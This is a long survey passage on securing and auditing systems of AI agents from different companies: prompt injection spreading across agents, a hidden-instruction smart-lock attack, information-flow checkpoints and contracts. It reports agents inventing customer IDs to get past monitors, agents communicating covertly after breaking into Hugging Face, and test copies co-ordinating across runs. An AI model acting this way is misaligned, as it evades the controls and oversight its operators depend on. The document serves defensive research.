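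At a success rate of 1.1%, each affected agent would have to reach more than 90 others for the instruction to spread, and at 8% it would have to reach at least 13. A procurement agent with three partners reaches far too few, but a single post on a busy platform could easily reach enough. These thresholds are rough. An instruction that must also make the agent repeat it should succeed less often, but an agent may trust a partner's message more than a web page.

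### Attempts and successes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was a large real-world example. Many of its users were OpenClaw agents. According to Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, a typical agent checked outside sources every 30 minutes to four hours, and joining Moltbook meant adding an instruction to fetch the latest posts and engage with them. Agents therefore kept reading text from strangers while holding their owners' credentials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one planted instruction could spread through an entire network like this.

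Reid and colleagues report 506 injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours. The figure comes from *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), in which researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments. That is about one attempt for every 45 items, though at least 60 of the attempts were duplicates from one account. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Michael Riegler explains that people had instructed the most active manipulators to behave this way.

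The 506 texts contained instructions aimed at other agents, but the count does not measure how many agents obeyed. An experiment by Zenity Labs gives better evidence of success. Its researchers published posts with links to a website they controlled, and The Decoder reported that more than 1,000 different agent endpoints visited it within a week. Posts that told a story worked, while crude injections did not, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of successes.

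Following a link is also a mild form of compliance. An agent meant to engage with posts may have good reason to open a link in one, and the researchers deliberately requested nothing harmful. The experiment shows that strangers could prompt many agents to act outside the platform. It did not test whether the agents would pass the instruction on, so it is not evidence that such instructions spread from agent to agent.

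### What the protocols have changed since

Both protocols have changed since the versions Zheng and colleagues tested. MCP's July 2026 release removes sessions, so the closed-session counterexample no longer applies as written. But none of the six authorisation changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) makes a credential expire when the user's task ends. They mainly help a client confirm which login service it is dealing with, keep each credential tied to that service and request the right permissions.

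The release adds one new requirement for servers, which may now ask the user for input only while handling a request from the client. It also standardises the labels that let developers trace a request from the host through a server to whatever that server calls next. If every component along the way kept its records, an investigator could use these labels to see that a file was read shortly after a web page. But MCP's tools page still only recommends user confirmation, and none of the listed changes makes the host responsible for stopping harmful flows between servers.

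A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, but AgentThread's tests used version 0.3.25 of the A2A developer kit. According to AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*, the new version deliberately leaves out built-in authorisation. AuthZed sells authorisation software, so it has an interest in this claim, but AGNTCY made a similar point in August when it wrote that neither A2A nor MCP settles what happens when an agent needs authority it doesn't have.

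A protocol could reasonably leave out such rules, because whether an agent may read a file after visiting a web page depends on the task. A general ban would block much useful work, such as comparing a supplier's online prices with a stored contract. But a protocol could require every bridge to have a named operator, a written policy and a record of what crossed it, without prescribing the policy. Until one does, a buyer whose agent receives an answer over A2A cannot tell whether part of it came from a stranger's text on a web page.

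## Enforcing rules across the whole system

Checks inside individual agents can miss a violation that involves several of them. Suppose a company forbids its agents to send private contact details to outsiders. One agent looks up a phone number, a second copies it into the notes for a meeting, and a third emails the notes to everyone invited, including some outsiders. A check inside the first agent would pass because the lookup was allowed. A check inside the third would also pass because the notes and recipients look ordinary, and that agent may not know that the number came from another agent's contact lookup.

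In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AgentSpec, another team's rule checker, with and without a record of earlier steps. Their policy forbade 172 of the test actions and allowed the other 128. Given only the pending action, AgentSpec stopped none of the forbidden ones. With the same rules and the record, it stopped 162 but also blocked 11 allowed actions. Most of the forbidden actions copied data from one app or tool to another, so the test was bound to favour a checker with a record.

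A record of earlier steps helps only if the checker can use it. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, stopped 78% of the forbidden actions when given each action alone, but 53% when Chen and colleagues put the earlier steps before the action as plain text.

### Labels that follow the data

Ordinary access control determines whether an agent may open a file or use a credential, but not what the agent does with it afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a secret key to upload software but should be able to send the key only to the deployment service. Information-flow control can express this rule by attaching a label to the key and checking the label whenever the agent tries to send something.

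Labels usually cover two properties, which *SPA* (2026) traces to older security models. Confidentiality concerns who may receive the data. Integrity concerns how far to trust it, so that text from a stranger's web page, for example, cannot trigger a payment. For confidentiality, let R(x) be the set of parties allowed to read x. If an agent produces y after reading x₁ to xₙ, then

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

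and the agent may send y only to parties in R(y).

Chen and colleagues describe a leak that this rule would stop. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Suppose all three departments may see staff costs but customers may not, and anyone may see the price list.

| Step | Who may read the material | Decision |
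|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent reads the payroll file | Accounting, finance, sales | Allow |
| Accounting agent sends staff costs to the finance agent | Accounting, finance, sales | Allow |
| Finance agent reads the price list | Everyone | Allow |
| Finance agent sends a report based on both to the sales agent | Accounting, finance, sales | Allow |
| Sales agent mails the report to a customer | Accounting, finance, sales | Block |

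The sales agent does not need to know that the payroll file exists. Software outside the agents passes the label along and decides whether to allow the email just before the mail tool runs. The company has to trust that software and whoever labelled the payroll file, and make sure no agent can send mail by another route.

The rule is crude because a language model mixes everything it reads. Nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs influenced which part of the output, so *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* concludes that the output must carry every restriction that applied to any input. Researchers call the resulting buildup of restrictions label creep. For example, once the sales agent has read the budget report, it can't even tell a customer that the chairs will arrive on Tuesday.

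Dividing the work among agents can limit label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that limiting sensitive tool calls to specific agents can reduce how much useful work labels block. For example, the company could assign customers' questions to an agent that never receives budget reports.

Another approach uses two models. One plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads the text but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how the systems CaMeL and FIDES use this split to keep the planner's label from becoming too restrictive. The split protects the plan better than the values that go into it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a scenario where a homeowner wanted to give a daughter access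 to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent carried out the plan as intended and gave the attacker access.

Some newer designs are less restrictive. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the agent that reads untrusted text call tools if the labels permit it, and reports that its system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced. *APPA* (2026) sends a temporary copy of the agent to read untrusted material and accepts the result only in a fixed form. It can also give a partial label to an unlabelled tool, which matters when the tool comes from another company.

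A trusted person or program can also relax a label, for example after confirming that a message contains only a delivery date. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests softer labels that estimate how much of the original information remains. The delivery date might then pass without review, but the company would depend on the estimate being right.

### One policy for every path

Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every agent, and no agent can waive it. Ji and colleagues built such a system, called SEAgent. Their main example is a confused deputy attack on a smart lock. A user installs a web browser application whose search agent has a hidden instruction to get the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent has no tool for this, so it broadcasts a request to the other agents in the home, and the smart lock agent unlocks the door.

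SEAgent draws a graph of each request as the agents work on it, with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. Each agent has a label that marks it as verified or unverified, and each tool has labels for properties such as the sensitivity of what it does. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. One policy blocks any path of the form

unverified agent → any intermediate steps → tool of more than low sensitivity

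The path from the search agent through the smart lock agent to the unlocking tool fits this pattern, so the door stays locked. A more persuasive message would not have helped the attacker, because the policy does not depend on the message's wording. However, SEAgent relies on correct labels and on tools from a trusted supplier, and it allows any flow that no policy describes.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 74 tools for tasks such as banking and travel, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks. SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected agent. It did slightly better on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but worse on those that needed two (71% against 79%). It wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia,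 which was labelled untrusted, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. In a second version of the test, which used SEAgent's memory module, SEAgent's average correctness was 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

The evidence for groups of agents is much weaker. The smart lock defence is a single worked case. Ji and colleagues also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with teams of nine and five agents, but they left out the labels and policies, so the results don't show how often the rules would obstruct legitimate co-operation. The teams also came from a benchmark rather than from separate developers.

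The policy that protects the front door would also stop the chair purchase, because the buyer treats the supplier's sales agent as unverified and its quotation leads through the procurement agent to a signed order. The buyer could mark the sales agent as verified, but SEAgent would then let a manipulated quotation through. A better solution would be to exempt quotations that arrive in a fixed form and stay below a price limit.

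### A checkpoint between agents and their tools

OpenAgentFlow, which Chen and colleagues presented in September 2026, is a checkpoint for agents built on different frameworks. It translates every pending action, such as a tap on a phone screen or a call to a payment service, into a common record of which agent is about to do what, where and with what data. The checkpoint can then allow, block or rewrite the action, or refer it for further review. Because the checkpoint examines actions, a company can change the rules without changing any agent.

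The checkpoint stores sensitive values that tools have returned during the session. If a contact lookup returned a phone number, the checkpoint detects that number in a later email, whichever agent wrote it. It ignores agents' accounts of where a value came from. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and language models judge the rest. An action that reaches a tool by another route goes unchecked, so the checkpoint must cover every route.

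| Test | Cases | Forbidden actions that got through | Allowed actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' main suite | 300 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Their wider set of threats | 200 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| AgentDojo-Traj, a public benchmark | 1,220 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Android emulator | 98 | 17.5% | 3.4% |

The fixed rules almost always took less than half a millisecond. Model judgements took longer, and the final model had to review 41% of the actions on AgentDojo-Traj. But when Chen and colleagues had the same model judge every action directly, it wrongly stopped 11.4% of the safe ones, so the earlier stages prevented many false alarms.

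The table covers decisions about single actions and does not show how many tasks the agents finished. It also provides little evidence about agents from different developers. The first two suites consist of scripted events. Each AgentDojo-Traj case starts with an empty session, so that benchmark hardly tests tracking values between agents. The evidence for this tracking comes mainly from cases that Chen and colleagues wrote themselves.

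The paper's main suite included ten leaks in which the sensitive value had changed form. The breakdown by category shows all ten getting through, but the overall score implies that the full system caught two. Matching values would also miss information that combines several values. A budget report would probably contain total staff costs instead of individual salaries, and a total matches nothing that the payroll tool returned. Labeling everything the finance agent writes would cover the total, but also harmless messages. A company therefore has to decide, for each kind of data, whether it would rather miss some leaks or block some legitimate work.

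*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the company registers each sensitive record in advance, along with its owner and permitted recipients. Whenever an agent tries to write or share something, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the relevant records, so it can in principle recognise a paraphrase. Ordinary code ensures that this comparison takes place, but the model can still get it wrong.

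### Choosing among agents' answers

Data controls can't tell whether an agent's answer is true. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, consider a manager agent that gives the same subtask to several agents, some of which may be malicious, and has to pick one answer. Their method, SecMAS, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. If there are m agents and at most f are malicious, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the

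m − f − 2

answers closest to it. The answer with the highest score wins. With ten agents and two attackers, each score depends on six other answers, so the attackers cannot win merely by agreeing with each other. A method called Krum uses nearly the same rule to protect machine-learning systems trained on many computers.

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks in education, finance, health care, law and news. Each system had four groups of ten agents, and two agents in one group were malicious. The strongest attack succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against other ways of combining answers, but almost never against SecMAS, even when the attacker knew the rule. Without an attack, SecMAS did about as well as the alternatives. Its main drawback is that ten agents have to do each piece of work.

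This test used the most varied agents of the three evaluations, with two frameworks and six models from four companies. But Wang and colleagues chose and configured all of them, so the agents were not independently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and reference answers, judged whether attacks had succeeded, and ran some of the agents.

The experiments are more encouraging than the accompanying theorem. For ten agents with two attackers, the theorem implies that if every honest answer has a similarity of at least 1 − ε to the correct answer, the chosen answer has a similarity above about

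1 − 10.2ε

where 1 is a perfect match. If the honest answers all reach 0.95, the theorem guarantees only 0.49 for the chosen one.

SecMAS also needs a majority of honest agents that can each answer the question. In the chair purchase, only the supplier's agent can look up the stock, so there is nothing to compare its answer with. Because the rule favours the most widely shared answer, it will select a mistake if most of the honest agents make the same one.

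### Contracts between agents

Engineers have another way to reason about a system whose parts they did not build. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component promises as long as its inputs meet certain conditions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents trained by trial and error instead of language models, uses the standard notation

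⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

for "component C guarantees G if A holds". Two contracts fit together when the guarantee of the first is enough to satisfy the assumption of the second. If ⟨A⟩ C₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ C₂ ⟨G⟩ are both true, the two components together guarantee G whenever A holds.

The buyer's procurement and payment agents could have these contracts:

| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | A manager has approved one order for at most €100,000 | Every payment request carries that order's number and asks for at most €100,000 |
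| Payment agent | Every payment request carries that order's number and asks for at most €100,000 | It pays at most one request per order number |

Together, the agents' promises guarantee that the buyer pays no more than €100,000 for the chairs. But if the payment agent promised only to pay each request once, the procurement agent could send two requests for €92,500 each. The buyer would then pay €185,000 even though both agents kept their promises.

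Contracts suit independent developers because each can check its own agent without seeing how the other works. Agents may also rely on each other's promises at the same time, which can work for rules that forbid something but does not ensure that anything gets done. If the buyer promises to pay once the chairs arrive and the supplier promises to ship them once the money arrives, both can keep their promises even if the buyer never pays and the supplier never ships.

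### Where the contracts break

A proof about the chair contract covers only the number in the amount field. If the two companies disagree about whether that number includes VAT, as in the earlier example, the buyer can owe more than €100,000 even though every promise holds. Other conditions are hard to express as a formula. For example, "Pay only if the chairs arrive in acceptable condition" requires judgement, and two models may classify the same scratch differently.

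Language models can translate such requirements into formal rules, but a well-formed rule may have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which 96% of GPT-4o's translations of planning problems had valid syntax but only 25% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34% of cases. These models are old and current ones are probably better, but a program that checks plans against a wrong rule can still report that an unsafe plan is safe. In a different test, asking users to clarify ambiguous phrases raised the accuracy of translations into logic from 44% to 86%.

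The test results behind a contract can also become outdated when a company changes its model. Suppose the supplier finds in testing that its agent breaks a promise in 1% of orders. If the supplier then switches to another model, that figure no longer applies, and the buyer may not hear about the change.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for contracts that state probabilities. If one promise fails at most 1% of the time and the next at most 2%, at least one of them fails in no more than 3% of cases, even if the failures are related. The 3% limit depends on the second agent meeting its 2% limit on the inputs that the first agent actually sends. A developer who tested the second agent only with its own partners has not measured its failure rate on those inputs.

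Promises are safer when ordinary code enforces them. If the payment system itself rejects a second payment for the same order, the promise still holds when the model is replaced. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against contracts as the agent works. In its example, the agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The system distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee, which would help companies work out whose system failed.

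*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) aims for proofs that hold for any agent, provided that isolation prevents the agent from acting outside the approved tools. Its method also records which conditions each proof depends on. If a payment provider changes its access policy, developers can find the affected contracts without checking everything again. They still have to check each new combination of modules for compatibility.

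### How much researchers have verified

Dantas and colleagues found no general method for verifying a system of language-model agents from contracts between its parts. Only two of the 38 studies they reviewed verified multi-agent systems. One checked how a model assigned jobs to factory robots, and the other checked agents' use of tools and skills. Both studies represented the whole system as a single machine with one set of states, which requires someone to have a complete description of the system.

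That approach also needs much more computation as agents are added. If each of ten agents can be in 100 different states, the joint system can have up to 10²⁰ states. For one widely used logic, the time needed to check a single agent grows polynomially with the size of its model. For several agents running together, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every such problem efficiently. When the agents have different private information, some questions about what a group of them could achieve together are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. These are worst cases, and individual systems may be much easier to check, but the difficulty explains the appeal of contracts, which avoid building the joint model.

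Researchers have had more success with fixed workflows. According to the survey, the AgentProof tool checked 18 workflows and found structural defects in 27% of them, while 55% broke a rule that required human approval. It can check a workflow of 5,000 steps in under a second, but only if the whole workflow is laid out in advance, and most agents choose their next step as they go. Monitors that check each action at run time can handle these agents, but they cannot check steps that the agent has not chosen yet.

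Agents may also complete little useful work when a monitor blocks their unsafe actions. In one experiment that the survey describes, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents then completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented customer IDs to get around the blocks. The experiment used two small open models, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study.

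A system called Agent-C had the opposite result. When GPT-5 was about to make a forbidden tool call, Agent-C steered it towards a permitted one. Compliance with the rules rose from 84% to 100%, and task success from 66% to 71%. An agent evidently needs a permitted way to continue, so a high blocking score like OpenAgentFlow's doesn't by itself show that a system is useful.

### A checkpoint without a common owner

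The usual objection to central enforcement is that someone must run the system and write its policies, and agents from separate organisations have no common owner to do this. SEAgent needs a graph of the whole interaction, and OpenAgentFlow needs every action to pass through its checkpoint. The operator would also see a great deal, since OpenAgentFlow's memory contains the sensitive values it searches for. Companies that hide their agents' tools from each other are unlikely to send private data through a partner's checkpoint.

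The objection is weaker for the many rules that depend on only one company's history. The payroll report stays inside the company until the sales agent tries to mail it, so the company's own checkpoint can stop the message. Each company can run such a checkpoint and treat everything from outside as untrusted. But it cannot control data it has already sent to another company.

The owner of a resource can also protect it without governing the agents. A bank can refuse a payment and a warehouse can refuse to release goods, whichever company's agent makes the request. But the bank needs reliable information about why the agent is asking, which the signed delegation records described earlier would help provide.

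Two companies can also agree on rules for their messages. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes software that checks whether messages between agents negotiating over A2A follow specific rules, without trying to prove how the agents will behave in every situation. A rule might require the total to equal the price times the quantity, or forbid an agent from accepting an offer that the other has withdrawn. Each company could run the same check on its own copy of the conversation, so neither would have to trust the other's software. But the check can't establish whether the supplier really has 320 chairs, because it covers only the messages.

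A marketplace or another neutral operator could run a checkpoint for everyone who trades there. This suits organisations that already accept common rules, but the operator would attract attackers, and its mistakes would affect every member.

None of these arrangements works well for rules that depend on what several companies have each disclosed. In the case of the employee with the special chair, every answer would have passed the checkpoint of the company that gave it. A shared checkpoint could have detected the pattern, but it would carry the same privacy risk as the pooled record described earlier. Companies that met in an open environment without a prior agreement would also have no one to run it.

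## Who can see, test and answer for the joint system

When a deal between different companies' agents goes wrong, each company can usually find out what its own agent did, but not always what happened between the agents. Reid and colleagues give three reasons: the companies cannot combine their records, none can see a pattern that runs across all of them, and none can test the complete system before using it.

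### A disputed order in three logs

Suppose the chair purchase ends in a dispute. The buyer has paid €92,500 for 500 chairs, but only 320 have arrived by 1 March. The supplier says its sales agent announced a split delivery one minute before the procurement agent signed the order. The buyer says it received no such message.

| Question | Buyer's log | Supplier's log | Payment company's log |
|---|---|---|---|
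| What did the procurement agent sign? | 500 chairs by 1 March | The same order, as received | No record |
| Did the sales agent have the true stock figure? | No record | Yes, it had just checked | No record |
| Did the sales agent announce a split delivery? | No such message | Yes, at 10:03 | No record |
| Could the procurement agent sign for this amount? | Yes, up to €100,000 | No record | No record |
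| When did the money leave? | Only the request, at 10:05 | Only the later receipt | 10:06 |

Each log is a good record of its own company's activity, but two of them conflict on the most important question, whether the message reached the buyer. The message may have been lost on the way, the buyer's software may have failed to record it, or someone may have edited a log. Matching the entries also takes work, because the buyer files the deal under an order number and the supplier files it under a quotation number. If their clocks differ by two minutes, nobody can tell from the timestamps whether the announcement came before the signature.

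A complete record might not settle who was at fault either. Reid and colleagues note that the decisive step can be hard to identify in a long chain, and that sometimes there isn't one. Perhaps the announcement did arrive, in a free-text note. The procurement agent was instructed to check the price and the date field, and the sales agent to treat silence as consent. Both agents worked as intended, so the failure came from the combination of their instructions. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards. The contract could say, for instance, that the seller is responsible for any shortfall the buyer has not confirmed.

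The trail can also lead to an agent without identifying its principal. This happens when several people's agents share one account, or when one agent serves several people and its log doesn't record whose task it was doing.

### Identities and signed records

To join their logs, the companies first need a reliable way to tell which agent belongs to whom. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and number plates as well as on well-trained drivers. Their equivalent of the number plate is identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it in a dispute, much as internet providers can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation.

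They also propose giving each running copy of an agent an ID, which could link any helpers the copy creates back to it. Ordinary login tokens don't provide this link because each works for a single service and can't be used to track an agent from one company to another.

An agent's identity shows whom to hold responsible but not whether the agent is any good, and certificates of quality can mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

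Once the agents have identities, each company can sign the log of its own agents' actions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest chaining the entries so that nobody can alter an old one unnoticed:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, record n)

Here H is a hash function, and hₙ is the fingerprint stored with the nth record. Changing one record changes every fingerprint after it. A company could still recalculate its whole chain in secret, so its partners need copies of recent fingerprints. If the buyer and supplier had exchanged fingerprints when the order was signed, the supplier could not have inserted the 10:03 message a month later. They could have done this without showing each other their logs, because a fingerprint does not contain the record. Only an arbitrator would need to see the disputed entries.

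But as Reid and colleagues point out, a signature commits a company to its record without proving that the action took place. The supplier could have logged an announcement at 10:03 that it never sent. A signed receipt from the other side would settle this, because the supplier would have one only if the announcement had arrived. Reid and colleagues also propose that each agent issue a structured statement of the terms before committing to a deal. One statement would have listed 500 chairs by 1 March and the other 320, and simple software could have detected the mismatch and stopped the order.

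### Patterns that no participant can observe

Some failures leave nothing suspicious in anyone's log. Suppose 100,000 households use agents to choose an energy supplier, and one supplier cuts its price slightly. Within minutes, 60,000 agents switch to it. The supplier can't cope with the demand and raises its price, so the agents move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then has to raise its price too. Every household's log shows a series of sensible decisions, and each supplier sees only its own customers come and go. Reid and colleagues describe a cycle of this kind and cite the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US share values.

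Pricing agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages, if each learns that its competitors match any price cut. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others, which found that margins at German petrol stations with only one or two competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but language-model agents have behaved similarly in simulations. Sellers profit from this behaviour, so they have little reason to look for it.

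A marketplace operator could look for patterns across agents, since it can compare everyone's prices and trades. In an open environment, no operator can see all of this activity. Reid and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues both propose circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which slow or pause trading when activity crosses a threshold. Both would hide the thresholds from participants, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who took control of such a system could disable it or use it as a weapon.

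Shared incident reports are an easier way to find some of these patterns. If the sales agent has made the same mistake about split deliveries with 40 buyers, each buyer has seen only one odd order, but 40 reports in one place would point to a fault in the agent. Reid and colleagues find that public collections such as the AI Incident Database mostly record harms that are already public. The subtler failures that companies discover internally go unreported, partly because companies fear for their reputation.

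Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, which aviation already uses. They would also let agents report on the agents they deal with. These reports could reveal problems with agents on private computers, which no provider monitors, but agents could also produce huge numbers of convincing false reports. Somebody would have to filter the reports and act on them. In 2025, Chan and colleagues knew of no general system for AI incidents that committed a government or the industry to respond.

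### Connections that nobody had counted

Monitoring or testing a joint system requires knowing which agents belong to it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They were connected through a shared environment, which a diagram of the approved connections would not have shown. All of them came from OpenAI, so the incident is not evidence of how agents from different developers treat each other. But if a developer can overlook a connection between its own agents, a group of companies can hardly assume that it has found every connection between theirs.

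The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar case the same summer. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to co-ordinate with agents in other test runs.

Shared files can also connect agents from different developers. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies work in one digital environment. Reid and colleagues recount how, in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude agent asked to look it up created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

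### A joint system that nobody can test

A company that owns all its agents can put them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, and watch them work together. If the agents belong to a buyer and a supplier, the two companies would have to run such a test together, and even then it would cover only one combination of agents.

Suppose a marketplace has 20 procurement agents, 50 sales agents and 5 payment agents. They can form 5,000 different trios with one agent of each type. Agents do not behave identically every time, so each trio needs repeated trials. If a trio fails in one deal out of 1,000, a test of 300 deals has a 74% chance of showing no failures. The marketplace would need to test about 3,000 deals per trio to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 15 million deals for all the trios. When a supplier then updates the model behind one sales agent, the results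 for 100 trios are out of date.

Nobody will test everything, so a marketplace would have to focus on common combinations and expensive mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend requiring joint tests for membership, running them in a shared sandbox that resembles the real market, and making the results available to all participants. Companies may resist because a realistic test would show competitors how their agents bargain.

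Several groups are developing such test environments, but the methods are still immature. Anderson found that system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results, contained almost no multi-agent evaluations in August 2026. The exceptions were some basic tests of Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena.

### Testing against stand-ins

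A company that can't arrange a joint test can simulate the other side. The buyer might test its procurement agent against simulated sales agents, or against copies of itself playing the seller. This is cheap and can find many faults. Reid and colleagues also suggest introducing faults on purpose, such as late replies, malformed messages and contradictory tool results.

However, the stand-ins reflect what the buyer expects sellers to be like. Copies of the buyer's own agent are especially poor for finding misunderstandings because they probably interpret "deadline" the same way it does. The two agents in the maze confused rows and columns only because they used different conventions. The buyer can reduce the problem by using models from several developers and giving the stand-ins different conventions and motives, but it still has to think of those differences itself.

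Even a realistic stand-in may not show what the real agent will do. Reid and colleagues distinguish between what an agent can do and what it tends to do under particular conditions. For example, a seller's agent may bargain honestly over test orders but bluff when a large contract is at stake. No number of honest deals in testing can prove that an agent is incapable of bluffing, although a single bluff is enough to prove that it is capable.

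The market also changes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests when it has a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens for the same scarce slots. Some companies tested their customer service agents with people and have not begun to adjust to the requests they now receive from customers' agents. Passing tests against stand-ins therefore justifies starting with small orders, but not removing the spending limit.

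### Time to object and rules for disputes

If testing can't prevent every failure, the companies need a way to stop or reverse a bad deal. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. For the chair order, a manager might have 24 hours to read a summary of the deal while the supplier reserves the chairs but doesn't ship them.

The delay has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues note that merchants find it harder to predict demand when customers can undo their orders. Buyers may also supervise their agents less carefully if someone else pays for mistakes, though an insurer could limit this by making them pay part of each loss. Some actions, such as leaking a budget to a competitor, cannot be undone even if the company gets its money back. A cooling-off period therefore suits large orders for ordinary goods better than small purchases or exchanges of data.

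After the period ends, the parties have to rely on dispute rules. These should name an arbitrator, specify which evidence counts and give an authoritative reading of the contract's terms. If the chair contract recognised only changes with a signed receipt, a supplier without one would lose the dispute, and the arbitrator would not need to decide whose log to trust.

### What exists in late 2026

The table lists who would have to act on each remedy and what is available, based mainly on the position Reid and colleagues described in August 2026.

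| Remedy | Who has to act | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | An issuer that companies widely trust | Mature technical standards and separate systems for card payments, but no general issuer for agents |
| Signed, joined logs | Every participant and the operator of a shared log | The cryptography, and MCP's new labels for tracing requests. Companies do not join their logs by default |
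| Shared incident reports | Companies, and a body that investigates | Public databases of known harms |
| Joint test environments | A marketplace or group of companies | Early research projects |
| Dispute rules | The contracting parties or a marketplace | Ordinary marketplace procedures, which work at human speed |
| Cooling-off and reversal | Marketplaces, banks and sellers | Reversal of some payments, but no system that works across platforms |

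Payments have advanced furthest. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. Card networks could add agents to an existing institution because they already had members, common rules and a process for disputes, but most agents have no such institution behind them. Reid and colleagues want an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that made website certificates nearly universal, but no organisation has taken on the job.

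Chan and colleagues point out that some measures depend much less than others on widespread adoption. An agent's ID is useless if nobody else recognises it, but a buyer that requires a manager's approval for large orders is safer as soon as it adopts the rule. The buyer can also demand signed receipts from its regular suppliers without waiting for a worldwide standard.

### How much of this is new

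Companies have always dealt with people and firms whose inner workings they can't see. They manage this by separating duties, keeping audit trails and investigating suppliers before signing contracts. Reid and colleagues think organisations should extend these practices to agents rather than reinvent them. The chair dispute supports this view. A clause on partial deliveries and a rule to pay only for delivered chairs, neither of them specific to AI, would have prevented most of the trouble.

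Reid and colleagues also argue that agents break some of the assumptions behind these practices. The first is that people have time to intervene. If agents send a manager 120 requests an hour, the manager has only 30 seconds for each. Companies can limit the number of requests and plant known errors among them to measure how many the manager catches.

A sales clerk who misunderstands a rule spoils only their own orders, but a flaw in a sales agent can recur in every copy at once. A manager can also ask a clerk why they did something, whereas an agent's written reasoning may not match what led to its action. Reid and colleagues add that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent. They can still deter the company that deploys it, and stock exchanges have decades of experience with automated trading, so even the newer problems are somewhat familiar.

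### Groups of agents as a safety problem

Some researchers argue that safety work should study groups of agents in their own right. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will interact. They classify the resulting failures by the agents' goals and by how people want the agents to behave. Agents with the same goal may fail to co-ordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that should compete may collude.

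Making each agent loyal to its principal isn't enough. Even perfectly loyal agents can fight if their principals' interests conflict, and those that set prices can collude at customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues therefore want developers to test groups of agents for dangerous abilities, and lawyers to work out who is liable for harm that no single system caused.

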